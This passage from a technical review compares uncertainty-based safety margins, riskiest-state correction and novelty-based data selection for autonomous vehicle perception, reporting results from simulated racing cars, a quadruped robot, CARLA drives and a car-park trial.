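In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) tested a margin that widens on unfamiliar inputs. Their method uses the perception network's uncertainty, not nearest-neighbour distance, and their main test uses lidar instead of a camera. They compared two uncertainty scores, a deep ensemble and SCOD. The ensemble runs five copies of the network and measures how much their outputs differ. SCOD uses one network and checks whether its response to the input resembles its responses to the training data.

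Yun and Azizan convert uncertainty into a margin by dividing the perception error by the uncertainty for each calibration example and keeping the largest ratio. On the road, the margin is this ratio times the current uncertainty. A single example with low uncertainty and a noticeable error can make the ratio very large, so they first remove examples whose uncertainty is more than one standard deviation from the mean.

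The vehicle was a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to drive around a single obstacle to a goal. Its network was trained on small round obstacles and then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with each filter, and each uncertainty score's AUROC for recognising the unfamiliar obstacles.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Deadlocked | Collided | AUROC |
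|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0.956 |
| Margin from deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 0.997 |

The deep ensemble was better at recognising unfamiliar obstacles but much worse for driving. On familiar data, both scores typically gave a distance margin of 0.16 to 0.18 metres. On unfamiliar obstacles, SCOD's uncertainty rose about 2.5-fold, which widened the margin to roughly 0.4 metres. The ensemble's uncertainty often rose tenfold or more, which widened the margin to 1.8 metres or more, and the car could no longer find a way past. A graded response therefore depends on how far the score rises, which AUROC does not measure.

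The SCOD margin was also an unreliable error limit. The true distance to the obstacle lay within the predicted range only 21% of the time, and the true angle 54% of the time. The car still avoided every collision, but it might not with several obstacles or moving ones.

Removing the outliers was essential. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all of them, SCOD's success rate fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. Replacing the uncertainty with a disparity score would lead to the same difficulty. The outliers would be examples with a small distance and a large error, which are familiar scenes that the detector gets wrong, such as the half-hidden pedestrian. Removing them keeps the car moving, but the margin then doesn't account for some of the errors that matter most.

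A second test used colour camera images on a simulated four-legged robot. Training scenes were clear and contained a sphere, while test scenes were washed out to imitate dense fog and contained a cube. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials without a margin and in none with either margin. The robot had no goal to reach, so this test could not show whether it would have become stuck.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

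*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) changes the controller's input instead of widening its margin. The simulated car follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. YOLOv8n detects the vehicle ahead, and another network, LaneNet, finds the lane. The software uses both outputs to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the heading.

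A Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of answers instead of one, then lists the true states that could have led to these estimates. The controller acts on the riskiest of them. For example, if the estimated distance is 20 metres but the true distance could be from 14 to 23 metres, the controller acts as if it were 14 metres.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of track, weather and controller in CARLA. All 54 drives were safe with the true values from the simulator, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the networks' estimates. The correction made 33 (73%) of the other 45 drives safe, and these drives took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

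The method guarantees safety only if the list of states always includes the true one. In separate test data, the list included the true state for 91.2% of the examples. In all 12 drives that remained unsafe, the list omitted it at some point.

The Bayesian network learned from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states in 20 kinds of weather, so it had examples of how perception fails in fog and rain. A nearest-neighbour monitor needs no such examples. The Bayesian network receives only the three estimates, not the image, so it can't detect that the image is unfamiliar. A system could account for this by widening the range of possible states when the disparity score is high, but Miao and colleagues did not try this.

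### Saving unfamiliar scenes for retraining

A car records far more data than it can upload. *Connected Dependability Cage* reports that the sensors of one research vehicle produce 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, or about a terabyte on a 30-kilometre trip. The car can use a disparity score to select a small part of this data for upload. Because the result isn't needed immediately, the car can run an exact search after parking.

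False alarms waste only storage and an engineer's time, so engineers can set the threshold according to how much data the car can upload. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem, because images of one odd shop front could fill the whole upload quota. To avoid this, the software could add each saved image to a temporary reference set, so that later images like it score low.

*Connected Dependability Cage* reports a trial of the full cycle with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. Instead of nearest-neighbour distance, the monitor used networks that learn to reconstruct familiar camera images. It flagged a pedestrian lying on the ground, which triggered an emergency stop and a recording. After retraining with the recorded data, the perception model recognised the pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

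This shows that the parts work together, but the second test repeated the scene that had supplied the new training data. With a nearest-neighbour monitor, the absence of an alarm would be even weaker evidence that the detector had improved. Adding the recorded images to the reference set immediately lowers the distance score for that scene, whether or not the detector has learned to recognise the pedestrian. Engineers should therefore retrain and test the detector before they update the reference set.

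Unfamiliar scenes may also not be the most useful ones. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tried to find driving clips worth a human's attention, such as those with reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. Their main score was the error of a network that predicts the features of a partly hidden clip from its visible parts. When the interesting clips came mostly from other datasets than the routine ones, average precision was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for random selection, but this mostly reflected differences between the datasets. When all the clips came from one dataset, nuScenes, average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for random selection.

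A nearest-neighbour score on the same features did no better within nuScenes. This result is a reason for caution, but it is not a complete test of the idea, because Pavuluri and colleagues averaged each clip into a single vector, which would dilute a small object like a dog, and because a reckless manoeuvre can look ordinary to an object detector. A simple classifier trained on labelled clips reached 0.50 with the same features, so engineers could use their verdicts on the saved scenes they have reviewed to improve the selection.

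Manufacturers should also save some scenes at random. The detector also needs more examples of scenes like a pedestrian half hidden by a van on a familiar street, which a filter based on distance would rarely select.
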